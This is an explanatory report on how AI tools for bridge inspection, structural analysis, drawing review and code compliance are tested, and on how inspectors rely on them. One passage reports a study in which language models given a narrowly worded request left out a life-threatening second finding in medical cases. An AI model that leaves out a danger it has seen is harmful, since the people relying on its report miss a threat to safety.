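The software may also have relied on the inspectors' marks to find cracks. Every test image had these marks, and so did some of the others in the collection. A network trained on such pictures could learn that handwriting and short lines on painted steel usually come with a crack. Since the lines sit at the ends of the crack, a box drawn around them would be about the right size. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the paper reports no test with the marks painted out, which would be a simple check.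 Another would be to add marks to photographs of sound steel and see whether the software reports cracks there.

An inspector who photographs a known crack points the camera at it, checks the focus and may have scraped off paint to find its ends. A drone on a fixed route does none of this, so software would probably detect a smaller share of the cracks in its photographs, even at the same resolution. However, Kompanets and colleagues expect automated inspection to make it easier to get good images of small cracks.

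The rate of false calls is also uncertain. Every test image shows a crack, so the 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to the rate on photographs of sound steel, which would make up most of a real inspection. Some false calls could be real cracks that nobody had outlined. The researchers appear to have chosen the threshold using the same images they measured performance on, which tends to make a result look slightly too good. The software missed 10 per cent of the 239 cracks, so the shape of the curve depends on only about 24 misses.

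The human curves came from other structures, and no inspector examined the 239 cracks without knowing where they were, so part of the gap between the curves may reflect differences in the cracks, lighting or access. A fair comparison would send inspectors and a drone separately to the same structure, with cracks that neither had helped to find.

### Structures the software has not seen

An owner who buys a crack detector will usually run it on structures that were not in its training data. The position paper *Overview and Challenges of Computer Vision-Based Visual Inspection* lists poor transfer to new settings and a shortage of well-labelled photographs among the main obstacles to automating bridge inspection.

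Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Inspect Any Crack*, directly tested whether a crack detector works on datasets it was not trained on. They started with a general image program that its developers had trained to outline objects of all kinds, and adjusted a small fraction of its internal numbers using a large collection of crack images. The adapted program reached an F1 of 62.5 per cent on test images from the same collection and averaged 69.9 per cent on three other datasets without further training.

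The program's accuracy therefore did not drop sharply on unfamiliar images the way DeepCrack's did on the Polish researchers' pier. The higher average doesn't show that it works better on unfamiliar structures, because the three datasets may have been easier. The numbers also don't show that it is much worse than the building-crack program with an F1 of 98 per cent, because Rostami and colleagues scored pixels, while Zuo and colleagues scored boxes. A mask that follows every three-pixel-wide crack but lies one pixel to the side has a pixel F1 of only 67 per cent, the same as a program that misses half the cracks and outlines the others perfectly.

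The program also estimates crack width. The researchers measured the width with a caliper at 41 places, and the program's estimates were off by an average of 7.3 per cent when the images met their recommended resolution. For a crack 0.3 millimetres wide, that is an error of about 0.02 millimetres, which is good enough for most inspection reports. This accuracy applies only to cracks that the program has outlined.

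Scores can also fall sharply from one dataset to another. In *Multi-Module Collaborative Optimization Model for Pavement Crack Detection in Complex Environment* (2026), a program for detecting pavement cracks reached an F1 of 79.2 per cent on the researchers' own images and 65.4 per cent on a public dataset. Such a drop could have several causes, because a new dataset usually differs in the surface, the camera, the lighting and how people outlined the cracks. A bridge owner would learn more from a test that changed one of these at a time, such as photographing the same cracks with two cameras.

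### What a confidence score means

When software gives a possible crack a score of 0.9, there is a 90 per cent chance that the crack is real only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the marks with that score are real cracks. Inspectors may read the score this way even when the software isn't calibrated. To check calibration, researchers group the marks by score, have people examine them, and compare the share of real defects in each group with the score.

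Neither the pier study nor the steel-bridge study reports such a check, but their thresholds are a reason for caution about the scores. Wójcik and Żarski had to lower the threshold to 6 per cent to get any marks, and most of those were wrong. Kompanets and colleagues used a threshold of 1 per cent, but their program made false calls in only a fifth of the images. Similar scores clearly meant different things in the two programs, and an inspector who dismissed every mark scored below 50 per cent might have missed real cracks on the steel bridges.

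A threshold that worked on one structure may also be wrong for the next. An owner could have a person search a random sample of the new photographs for defects without seeing the software's marks, then use the results to reset the threshold. The sample would have to include photographs the software left unmarked, because otherwise it couldn't reveal any misses.

### Dangers that nobody asked about

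A defect-detection program can identify only the kinds of defect its developers trained it to find. The Bridge Engineering Center's program, for example, detects cracks and spalling, which is concrete breaking away from the surface. A program like this can't identify a missing bolt in the same photograph.

Language models that accept images could in principle report anything they detect, but a narrow request can make them leave things out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a nodule, given as the reason for the scan, and a second, life-threatening finding. When told to report all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. When told to work up the nodule in detail, they reported it 8 to 53 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When told to report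 only the nodule, no model mentioned the second finding.

Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked AI models to count the pairs of ribs. Two of the models never mentioned the star in their answers, although they usually reported it when asked to describe everything in the image.

The effect differed greatly between models. In a further test on written cases, GPT-5 left out the second finding in every valid answer to a narrow request, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. Having another model review each report with an open question recovered all 24 omitted findings in one trial, but also raised false alerts in 12 per cent of cases with no second danger.

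This single-author preprint used pictures containing artificial objects and had other language models judge the answers. It covers medicine and, more briefly, driving, where the effect was weaker, but not buildings or bridges. It is still reasonable to suspect that a model told to measure the cracks in a concrete beam might not mention that the beam has slipped on its bearing. An engineer could easily test this by running the same inspection photographs with a narrow request and an open one, then comparing the reports.

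### What no photograph shows

A photograph records only the surface of a structure, so some defects don't appear in it at any resolution. Rust stains can show where steel is corroding inside concrete, but corrosion can advance without staining the surface. A photograph can't show a void in the grout around a prestressing cable, or a crack in a steel plate that another plate covers. A layer of concrete that has come loose underneath may also look sound, though tapping it can reveal the defect.

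If a defect leaves no trace on the surface, the probability of detecting it from a photograph is zero, however large it is. The Morandi Bridge in Genoa, whose collapse in 2018 killed 43 people, had steel cables encased in concrete stays. Wójcik and Żarski cite corrosion of those cables as the main cause. Engineers had already diagnosed the problem and scheduled repairs, so the collapse does not show that an inspection missed it. But a camera pointed at the stays would have recorded only the concrete. Examining the steel inside requires other methods, such as radar, ultrasound, magnetic measurements or opening up the concrete.

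## Tests of software that predicts loads or checks designs

A camera can record a crack in a beam but not the load the beam carries, so engineers have to calculate the load. Some now use learned models to speed up the calculation, or language models to set it up and to check designs against the building code. Researchers can test these tools without staging an inspection, by comparing their answers with a conventional calculation or the text of the code. The best tools come close to the reference answer on ordinary cases, but their errors tend to grow at the extreme loads that govern a design and when they have to work out a value that isn't written on the drawing.

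### How a learned model replaces an analysis

An engineer can use finite-element analysis to predict how a building would respond to an earthquake. The analysis computes the movement of every floor at thousands of successive moments, and one run of a detailed model can take hours. Estimating how often the floors will sway too far takes thousands of runs, because every earthquake shakes the ground differently.

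Developers can replace most of those runs with a learned predictor, called a surrogate model. They run the full analysis for a few hundred or a few thousand combinations of inputs, such as column sizes and ground motions, then fit a neural network to some of the results and test it on the rest.

*Transfer Learning-Based Surrogate Modeling for Nonlinear Time-History Response Analysis* (2025) describes a test of a surrogate model that predicts how a building responds to earthquakes. The researchers picked 10,000 ground motions at random, in line with the shaking expected at the site over 50 years. For each one, they compared the surrogate's predictions of peak floor acceleration and drift with the results of the full analysis. Drift is how far one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below, divided by the storey height. A sample this large should include some rare, violent shaking, for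 which engineers most need accurate predictions.

Some developers also build the equations of motion into the network. *A hierarchy of physics-embedded neural operators for structural dynamic surrogate modeling* (2026) reports the errors of several such networks tested on a tower. The test covered ten tower designs, seven inputs acting in one direction and five places on the structure. For displacement, the most accurate network had an average error of 0.72 per cent and a maximum error of 2.1 per cent.

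According to the paper, the largest error applies only to displacement, and errors in other responses could be larger. Ten designs are also too few to establish a worst case. Even an eleventh design from the same population would have a one-in-eleven chance of a larger error than any of the first ten.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that software solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations and inputs describe the real structure. For a steel beam, engineers can verify the software by comparing the sag it computes with the result of a textbook formula. They can validate it by hanging weights from the real beam and comparing the computed sag with the measured sag.

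In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the finite-element solver in their design software on ten standard verification cases. For simple beams, the solver had to come within 1 per cent of the textbook answer. For frames and trusses, they compared it with a separate commercial program and allowed a difference of 2 to 3 per cent.

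The two surrogate tests described above also compare one calculation with another, so they verify the surrogate but do not validate it. If the foundations in the finite-element model are stiffer than the tower's real ones, a surrogate that reproduces the model to within 1 per cent will also be wrong about the tower.

A study at the University of East London made one such assumption. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI uses Northridge and Kobe earthquake records to spot hidden building risks*, the researchers simulated a five-storey concrete frame under two recorded earthquakes, with its base fixed in place. The simulation therefore left out any movement of the foundations, as would a surrogate fitted to its results.

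The same study shows that a surrogate could predict drift perfectly and still miss a column with too little ductility. The largest drift was 0.45 per cent, well below the study's 1 per cent limit for a building that people can reoccupy immediately. But a ground-floor column had a ductility factor of 2.3, below the recommended minimum of 3, which means that it could not bend much further once its reinforcement began to yield.

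Engineers can validate a model of an existing bridge by driving trucks of known weight across it and measuring the strain. This checks the model at ordinary loads but provides much less evidence about how the bridge would respond to a flood or a major earthquake, because steel and concrete behave differently once they begin to yield or crack.

### Average error and the load that governs design

A low average error can hide an unsafe error at the highest load. Wind pressure gives a simple example, because it rises with the square of the wind speed. For a speed v in metres per second, the pressure p in pascals is roughly:

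p = 0.613v²

Suppose a developer doesn't know this formula and fits a straight line to gusts between 20 and 30 metres per second. The best-fitting line is p = 30.65v − 378. The table compares the line with the formula.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Correct pressure (Pa) | Predicted pressure (Pa) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 245 | 235 | −4% |
| 25 | 383 | 388 | +1% |
| 30 | 552 | 542 | −2% |
| 50 | 1,533 | 1,155 | −25% |

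For gusts between 20 and 30 metres per second, the average error is about 1.1 per cent. Adding a few extreme gusts to the test would hardly change this. With 990 gusts from the training range and ten at 50 metres per second, it would rise to 1.3 per cent.

But engineers design a wall panel for the strongest gust it is likely to face. Suppose that gust is 50 metres per second and the code requires the panel to withstand 1.5 times the gust's pressure. An engineer who used the predicted pressure would design the panel to withstand only 1,732 pascals, which is 1.13 times the correct pressure. The panel would survive the gust, but without most of the margin meant to cover weak materials, poor workmanship and stronger wind.

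An average of absolute errors also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although overestimating pressure by 25 per cent wastes steel and underestimating it by the same amount can endanger people. A useful test would therefore report errors at the highest loads separately and show whether the predictions were too high or too low. The tower study does measure errors in the peak response separately from errors over the whole motion, because a prediction can follow most of a motion closely and still underestimate its peak.

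### Predictions outside the training range

No competent engineer would fit a straight line to wind pressure. A neural network trained on wind speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second would follow the curve much better in that range, but it would still have no training examples at 50 metres per second.

*A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) measured this effect in a temperature problem. All three surrogates had low errors on their training data but larger errors on rare, extreme cases. The most accurate one had the governing equations built into its training, but its worst error on a case outside the training range was still 15.6 times its average error. If a structural surrogate with an average error of 1 per cent behaved the same way, its worst error would be nearly 16 per cent.

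Some cases outside the training range had small errors, so software that warns users about every such case will give some unnecessary warnings. It could also miss some dangerous cases if it checks each input separately. Suppose the training examples include tall buildings on rock and low buildings on soft clay, but no tall buildings on soft clay. A tall building on soft clay would pass the check because its height and soil are each within the training range, even though the network was never trained on the combination.

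Developers can test how a model performs outside its training data by deliberately leaving out part of the input range. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) used twelve datasets to test a surrogate this way. The surrogate predicts efficient shapes for loaded parts, and one dataset left out some of the angles at which the force could act. Errors were generally larger in regions where the surrogate had less information during training.

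Some surrogates give a range, such as a drift between 0.4 and 0.5 per cent, as well as a single prediction. A common method is to fit several networks and use the differences between their predictions to measure uncertainty. But the networks can all be wrong in the same direction. In the wind example, straight lines fitted to several large samples of gusts would nearly agree at 50 metres per second and all be too low.

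Developers can check such ranges against the full analysis. About nine in ten of a surrogate's 90 per cent ranges should contain the computed answer. Developers also need to repeat the check on the strongest loads alone, because ordinary loads make up most of the test data. The temperature study leaves setting reliable limits on prediction errors to future research.

### Rules that an engineer can read

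The rule-based checker in Luo and colleagues' software fails a simply supported beam if it sags by more than its span divided by 250, and shows by how much the sag exceeds that limit. The limit for an 8-metre beam is 32 millimetres, so a beam that sags 34 millimetres fails. The checker always gives the same result for the same input. The company Archistar claims in *How AI Plan Review Software Leads to Faster Permit Approvals* that its own checker shows the code clause, the measured value and the place on the plan for each result, which would let a reviewer check the result quickly.

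A language model can interpret clauses that nobody has turned into rules, including vague ones, and can take a drawing or a plain question as input. However, it may give a different answer if asked the same question again, and its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

Models have particular difficulty with clauses that contain exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on written rules for eligibility and insurance cover. In the case they failed most often, they confused two routes to an exemption. The test didn't include building codes, but these codes contain many similar exceptions, such as different fire-separation distances for houses with sprinklers. Rerunning the same prompt and test program six weeks later did not reproduce some of the scores, so an accuracy figure for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

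Pete Jackson of the safety-testing company UL Solutions advised a meeting of Californian building officials against using predictive AI to design buildings or check them against the code, and recommended software with fixed rules instead (Archistar, 2026). Archistar, which describes the meeting on its website, sells such software and so has an interest in publicising this advice, but the advice is reasonable because an engineer can find and correct a fixed rule that is wrong. Many products use AI to extract dimensions from a drawing and fixed rules to check them, so a misread dimension can still lead to a wrong result.

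### Structural calculations by language models

A language model can also set up a structural analysis from a written request. It lists the joints, members, supports and loads, passes them to a conventional solver and reports the result. The solver does the arithmetic, so the main risk is that the model describes the structure incorrectly.

In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 50 ordinary analysis tasks, such as beams, trusses and frames. They ran each task three times and counted it as a success only if the structure, the computed response and every other required item were right. The models first had only general-purpose structural tools, then specialised ones with guidance and checks for each type of structure.

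| Share of attempts or tasks | General tools | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the structure matched the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Attempts in which every required item was right | 22.0% | 82.9% |
| Tasks that succeeded in all three attempts | 14.0% | 67.3% |

With general tools, the AI models produced what looked like a usable structural model in 87 per cent of attempts, but only about a quarter of those attempts succeeded. An engineer therefore can't treat a model file, or a report based on one, as evidence that the analysis is right. Every AI model did better with specialised tools. The best, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 97.3 per cent of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 91.3 per cent.

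The models also asked for clarification in about 96 per cent of the cases where an incomplete or contradictory request called for it. This matters because a solver can't detect a missing load case. If nobody specifies wind uplift on a light roof, the solver will correctly compute the effect of the other loads, and the roof may pass every check.

Results were worse when the models had to start from a picture or a drawing file. Across six combinations of models, 53.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the best combination reached 76.7 per cent. The models identified the type of structure about 80 per cent of the time but often got its supports, connections or loads wrong. Qin and colleagues required a close match to one reference model, so they may have marked a few reasonable alternatives as failures.

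Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could improve its designs using feedback from other software. They used 44 tasks covering five types of structure. After each design, a solver calculated the forces and sag, and a rule-based checker listed any violations and their size. The language model then revised the design, up to ten times. The share of designs that complied with the code rose from 56.8 to 98.6 per cent, and the designs used about 5.8 per cent less material. Using a different language model made no detectable difference, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the checker.

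The same checker appears to have guided the repairs and determined whether the final designs complied. The 98.6 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the language model can satisfy that checker. It's weaker evidence that the designs were safe, because they could have met every limit in the checker and still broken a clause it didn't include.

Nor would the checker have caught an error in the description of the structure. Luo and colleagues warn that language models can confuse the span of a beam with its total length, or get the direction of a load wrong. For a simply supported beam under a load spread evenly along it, the greatest bending moment is:

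M = wL² / 8

Here w is the load per metre and L is the span. If the model enters a span of 6 metres when the real one is 8, the solver calculates only 56 per cent of the correct moment. Sag depends on the fourth power of the span, so the calculated sag is only 32 per cent of the correct value. An undersized beam could then pass every check even though the solver works correctly.

Luo and colleagues' automatic checks confirm that the model has joints, supports and loads, but a beam of the wrong length would have all of these too. Their software therefore draws the structure for the user to confirm before the analysis starts. A wrong length can be harder to notice than an error in units. A span that is 2 metres too short gives a believable answer, whereas entering a load in newtons instead of kilonewtons makes the sag a thousand times too small, which should look absurd to an engineer.

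### Reading and changing drawings

The newest language models read engineering drawings well. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real bridge and tunnel drawings. Each question had six options, and the model had to pick every correct one and no others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93 per cent of questions about single sheets correctly, and 94.5 per cent when it had to find the relevant sheets in a set of about 30. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 72 per cent on single sheets, so results from even slightly older models can underestimate current ones.

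Zheng and colleagues also gave the models 19 tasks that required a new drawing after a dimension changed. GPT-6 Astra wrote only 48 per cent of the changed values correctly, and the best model wrote 49 per cent. Both removed more than 80 per cent of the values that needed removing, so they usually identified which values had to change but often miscalculated the new ones.

One task involved the reinforcement in an abutment cap, the concrete beam on which the end of a bridge rests. The new cap was wider and skewed, but GPT-6 Astra kept it rectangular. It gave one bar a length of 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712, left another bar unchanged and got all the totals wrong. The bar schedule still looked complete, so a reviewer would have found the errors only by recalculating the lengths. Such errors were common enough that both GPT-6 models would have scored higher if they had copied the old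 drawing unchanged.

The test's scoring program compares a model's drawing with the designer's and doesn't check whether the structure is strong enough. A low score therefore doesn't always mean the drawing is unsafe, and an accurate copy of an unsafe design would score well. The drawings in the test were also clean prints, whereas an engineer assessing an old bridge may have only a faded scan with handwritten changes.

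In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real construction documents and asked models to find them. On two tedious checks that a person could easily rush, GPT-5.4 scored 98 out of 100 for comparing the list of sheets with the sheets themselves, and 84 for finding references to details that didn't exist.

The models had much more trouble with labels that pointed to the wrong part of a drawing. They found every error they could detect from the text alone, but scored only about 5 per cent when they had to follow a line from the label to the object. The test covered only ten drawings and four models, and GPT-6 Astra, which was not among them, might do better. *AECV-Bench* (2026) also distinguishes understanding a drawing from reading the text printed on it.

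The lowest scores were for reviewing submittals, the documents in which a contractor proposes specific products for approval. The best score was 23 out of 100, partly because the models reported many problems that weren't there. The task also requires judgement, and Mankodiya and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might disagree with their marking. Three of the four authors work for Nomic, a company whose tools were part of the test.

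### Questions about building codes

A model that finds the right clause may still explain it wrongly. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the Hong Kong fire code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and architects and a fire engineer corrected them. On 400 multiple-choice questions, xAI's Grok-4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 86 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention Hong Kong, their scores fell to 84 and 81 per cent. A user who forgets to name the jurisdiction may therefore get another jurisdiction's rule.

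Open-ended questions are closer to what a designer would ask. Professionals rated five models' answers to such questions without knowing which model had produced each one, and average accuracy scores ranged from about 57 to 65. The scores reflect deductions for errors, not the percentage of correct answers. An answer lost 20 points for citing a real but irrelevant clause, 40 for leaving out critical information and 70 for making something up. It scored zero if it misunderstood the regulation completely.

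An average of 60 could therefore mean that every answer left out something critical, or that six in ten were perfect and the rest were completely wrong. A designer would need to know which, because checking an answer for omissions is different from checking it for invented content. The raters also disagreed strongly about 32 of the 100 open questions, which the researchers excluded, so some of the difficulty clearly lies in the code and in how professionals interpret it. Newer models would probably score higher, but there is no reason to expect them to resolve every disagreement between experts.

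### Seattle's trial of automated plan review

Cities have begun testing software that checks building plans before an official reviews them, but few have published error rates. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* gives them for a 2025 trial of CivCheck on plans for small residential buildings, such as houses and townhouses. CivCheck uses AI to extract information from the plans and fixed rules to check that information.

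In the first part, the city ran 29 old applications through the software to test whether it could detect missing or incomplete documents. Officials had originally given 90 reasons for rejecting these applications. The software had no check for 35 of those reasons. It found 48 of the other 55, or 87 per cent.

This figure is recall, the share of known faults that the software found, although the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (2026) calls it accuracy. The software found 53 per cent of all 90 faults. The test doesn't count faults that the officials had overlooked, so it has the same weakness as testing a crack detector only on cracks that inspectors have found.

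The software also requested four land surveys that officials had decided weren't needed. One was for a site with steep slopes, which normally require a survey. That rule is sensible, but waiving it was also sensible here because all the work was inside an existing basement.

In the second part, officials reviewed 57 current applications in their usual way and then looked at the software's results. The software agreed with their final decisions in 91.7 per cent of 1,262 checks. It passed an item that needed correction in 6.4 per cent of checks (about 81) and flagged an acceptable item in 1.9 per cent (about 24).

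The 6.4 per cent is a share of all checks, including those on items with nothing wrong. The share of faults that the software missed depends on how many items needed correction. If 200 did, the software missed about 40 per cent of them; if 400 did, it missed about 20 per cent. In the first case, a program that passed every item would have agreed with the officials 84 per cent of the time. CivCheck's staff also adjusted the checks during the trial, so the overall figure combines results from before and after the changes.

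The city projected that the median time for initial screening would have fallen from 54.5 to 29 days if, before applying, applicants had fixed every fault the software found. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reported this projection as an actual cut of about half, but the trial didn't measure how much time the software saves.

Even so, the trial supports using such software on routine requirements. In the applications the city sampled for common mistakes, officials found problems with smoke alarms in 44 per cent of structural and ordinance reviews, and problems with carbon monoxide alarms in the same share. A program can check every such requirement on every application. It can also do so before applicants submit their plans, so they can fix mistakes without waiting about a month for another round of review. One official in the trial said that finding common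 errors quickly left more time for complicated ones.

Incomplete applications also take up a lot of officials' time. At the meeting Archistar describes, Jesse Cardoza, the chief building official of Irvine, California, said his counter staff probably spend 60 per cent of their time on them. In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) considers load calculations, connection checks and code compliance well suited to automation because they are already highly structured, but he worries that young engineers will have fewer chances to develop judgement if software does this work.

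Poorly adapted software could cancel out the time savings. Clariti claims in *What early adopters are learning about AI plan review* that several local governments abandoned trials because the software raised too many false flags or didn't fit local rules. Clariti owns CivCheck and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence about its competitors.

Seattle's results provide almost no evidence about structural safety. Only two of the 67 rules in the second part of the trial came under the heading "Structural", one on design criteria and one on foundation drainage. Structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues about whether AI could assess complex engineering. The city recommended a larger trial limited to checking whether applications are complete.

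## Experiments on people who inspect with software

If a crack detector misses one crack in ten, the harm depends on whether the inspector keeps looking for the cracks it missed. Researchers can find out only by testing people and software together. The most informative experiments include deliberate software errors and compare how well people do on those cases with and without the software. Few experiments on structural inspection do this, but researchers have run stronger ones in factory inspection, airport screening and medicine, where people also search images for something small and easy to miss.

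### Trials with cracks and bridges

In *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*, Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a small wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear plants. Six participants steered it around a walled arena with a joystick, watched video from its camera and counted cracks in printed pictures of concrete on the walls. They practised on sample pictures, then did one three-minute run with plain video and another in which YOLOv8 drew green boxes around the cracks it detected. Half did the assisted run first, and the researchers moved the pictures between runs.

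The average share of cracks found rose from about 60 to 90 per cent, and all six participants did better with the boxes. They rated the mental demand of the task at 3.2 out of 10 with boxes and 7.8 without. Steering the robot took some of their attention, so the boxes may have helped them more than they would help someone studying photographs at a desk.

The trial provides little evidence about deference. Participants reported only a total, so someone who missed two cracks and counted two false calls would still have given the right total. The software made occasional false calls, which participants found distracting, but Kim and colleagues didn't count them. They also planted no errors and didn't report how many cracks the software found by itself in the arena. If it boxed 90 per cent of them, a person who just counted boxes would have scored 90 per cent. Kim and colleagues say larger and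 longer trials are needed before any conclusion about safety.

In *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard (2020) planted errors in the software's marks. Their 28 participants wore a headset, flew around a virtual bridge as if they were a drone, and looked for targets on its surface. On average, 60 per cent of the software's responses were correct marks, 20 per cent were misses and 20 per cent were false calls. Participants found significantly more targets when the software drew boxes than when it drew nothing, but the number they missed did not fall significantly, so the benefit is uncertain. The results also combine right and wrong marks, so they don't show how often people overlooked a target because the software had left it unmarked.

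Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, had people inspect a simulated bridge by drone, either without help or with software that was 80 per cent accurate. People's performance correlated with their vigilance, mental effort, gaze and visual scanning efficiency. In each condition, some gaze and scanning patterns were associated with a higher chance of missing something critical. These correlations don't prove that teaching people to look differently would prevent misses.

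In her dissertation, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (2024), Dalilian proposes a monitor that would detect when an inspector is likely to miss a crack. It uses a neural network to analyse the inspector's brain activity, eye movements and handling of the drone controls. A warning could prompt a second look, but the monitor would sometimes fail to warn or give a false warning.

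Other work on structures assumes how inspectors will behave. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes that software should only show possible cracks in a bridge deck, while inspectors remain responsible for examining the deck up close, measuring the cracks and rating the deck's condition. In tests, the software rarely missed a continuous crack. The proposal still depends on inspectors examining the unmarked concrete as carefully as they would without the software. Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues surveyed construction professionals and found early signs of automation bias, but a survey can't measure it well, because people may not notice when they defer to software.

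### When the mark is in the wrong place

Software can correctly report a defect in a picture but mark the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested how people respond to this mistake. In the second of their two experiments, 30 people inspected pictures of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 identical bars, and at most one bar had a small fracture.

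Before each picture, participants saw a message that the AI had judged the chocolate faulty or okay. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. There was no real AI. The researchers chose the messages and placed the boxes, so they controlled every error. Participants had five seconds to decide and didn't know how accurate the messages and boxes were.

| What the picture and the software showed | Wrong decisions with message only | Wrong decisions with message and box |
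|---|---|---|
| Fault present, message "faulty", box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, message "faulty", box somewhere else | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, message "okay", no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, message "faulty", box on a sound bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault, message "okay", no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. A well-placed box almost eliminated misses, while a misplaced one nearly doubled them.

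Eye tracking showed that this happened because many participants stopped searching too soon, though few gave up searching altogether. When a box was misplaced, they looked at the real fault in 54 per cent of pictures, compared with 75 per cent when there was no box. They also spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, instead of 2.6.

Many participants seem to have checked the box, found no fault there and concluded that the AI was wrong. They were not blindly obeying it, because its message correctly said that the chocolate was faulty, and anyone who simply obeyed would have been right every time. An inspector could similarly dismiss a shadow that the software has boxed in a photograph, rightly, but then move on to the next photograph and miss a real crack half a metre from the box.

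Across all the pictures, the boxes still cut wrong decisions from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent, because most boxes were in the right place. People missed about 31 fewer faults per 100 when the box was well placed than when there was no box, and about 25 more when it was misplaced. On these figures, boxes would reduce misses among flagged faults as long as more than about 45 per cent of the boxes were well placed (25 / (31 + 25)). But people may trust accurate software more and search less, and then each misplaced box would do more harm than it did here.

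Müller and colleagues review similar results from luggage screening, mammography and surgery, where people found more of the marked targets but missed more of the unmarked ones. In luggage screening, marks helped most when the target was hard to recognise or the screener was inexperienced. In one mammography study, weaker readers did better with marks and stronger readers did worse. Another study compared ways of marking tumours on medical images. Full circles helped people find tumours inside the marked area more than broken circles did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it.

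### Radiologists who gave the software too little weight

People can also lose the benefit of good software by discounting it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced specialists as the right answer.

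The AI's predictions separated sick patients from healthy ones better than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists, on a standard measure. Seeing these predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the clinical history did, reducing their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4 per cent.

When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them, and the average gap shrank by 18 per cent. Seeing the estimates improved their performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were already confident that a condition was absent. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

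To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

log(odds with AI) = b × (evidence from AI) + d × log(odds without AI)

The odds come from the radiologist's own estimate of how likely the condition is to be present. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A person who weighed both sources correctly would have b and d equal to 1. The researchers call it "automation bias" when b is larger than d, and "automation neglect" when b is smaller. Their best estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, which is strong automation neglect.

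The same formula can be used for cracks. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a dark line is a crack, or odds of 1 to 4. The software then marks the line, and its mark is 16 times as likely on a crack as on sound concrete. If the two judgements are independent, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. An inspector who weighed the evidence as the radiologists did would reach only 38 per cent, and might decide not to look more closely.

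Underweighting alone can't explain why uncertain predictions made the radiologists worse, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight should still gain something from it. The researchers found that the radiologists also made a second mistake: they treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though both judgements came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition is rare and the AI puts its probability at 40 per cent because of a faint shadow. That is well above the usual rate, so the radiologist raises their own estimate. But they had already examined the shadow and dismissed it, so they have now counted it twice. An inspector could do the same when a program flags a stain that the inspector has already judged harmless.

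These estimates are for the whole group. Individual radiologists weighed the evidence differently, and 48 per cent of them did improve with the AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also reports more under-reliance than over-reliance. Participants from West Point, the US military academy, and from the general public first made an identification, then saw advice, some of it from AI. In both groups, people more often kept a wrong answer despite correct advice than switched to a wrong answer because of bad advice. The experiment covers only commission errors, so it can't show how often people overlook a crack that a detector fails to mark.

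### Why people rely too much or too little

Marks change where people look and how much work it takes to disagree. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment in its discussion of automation bias. Each participant checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect".

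People who had to enter a figure when they disagreed with the software rejected fewer of its figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. In a bridge inspection, extra work that makes people more willing to accept the software's findings could be harmful, because accepting a false all-clear is usually worse than checking a sound weld twice. Disagreeing may also take far more work than typing a number, since an inspector who adds a missed defect may have to measure it, describe it and arrange another visit.

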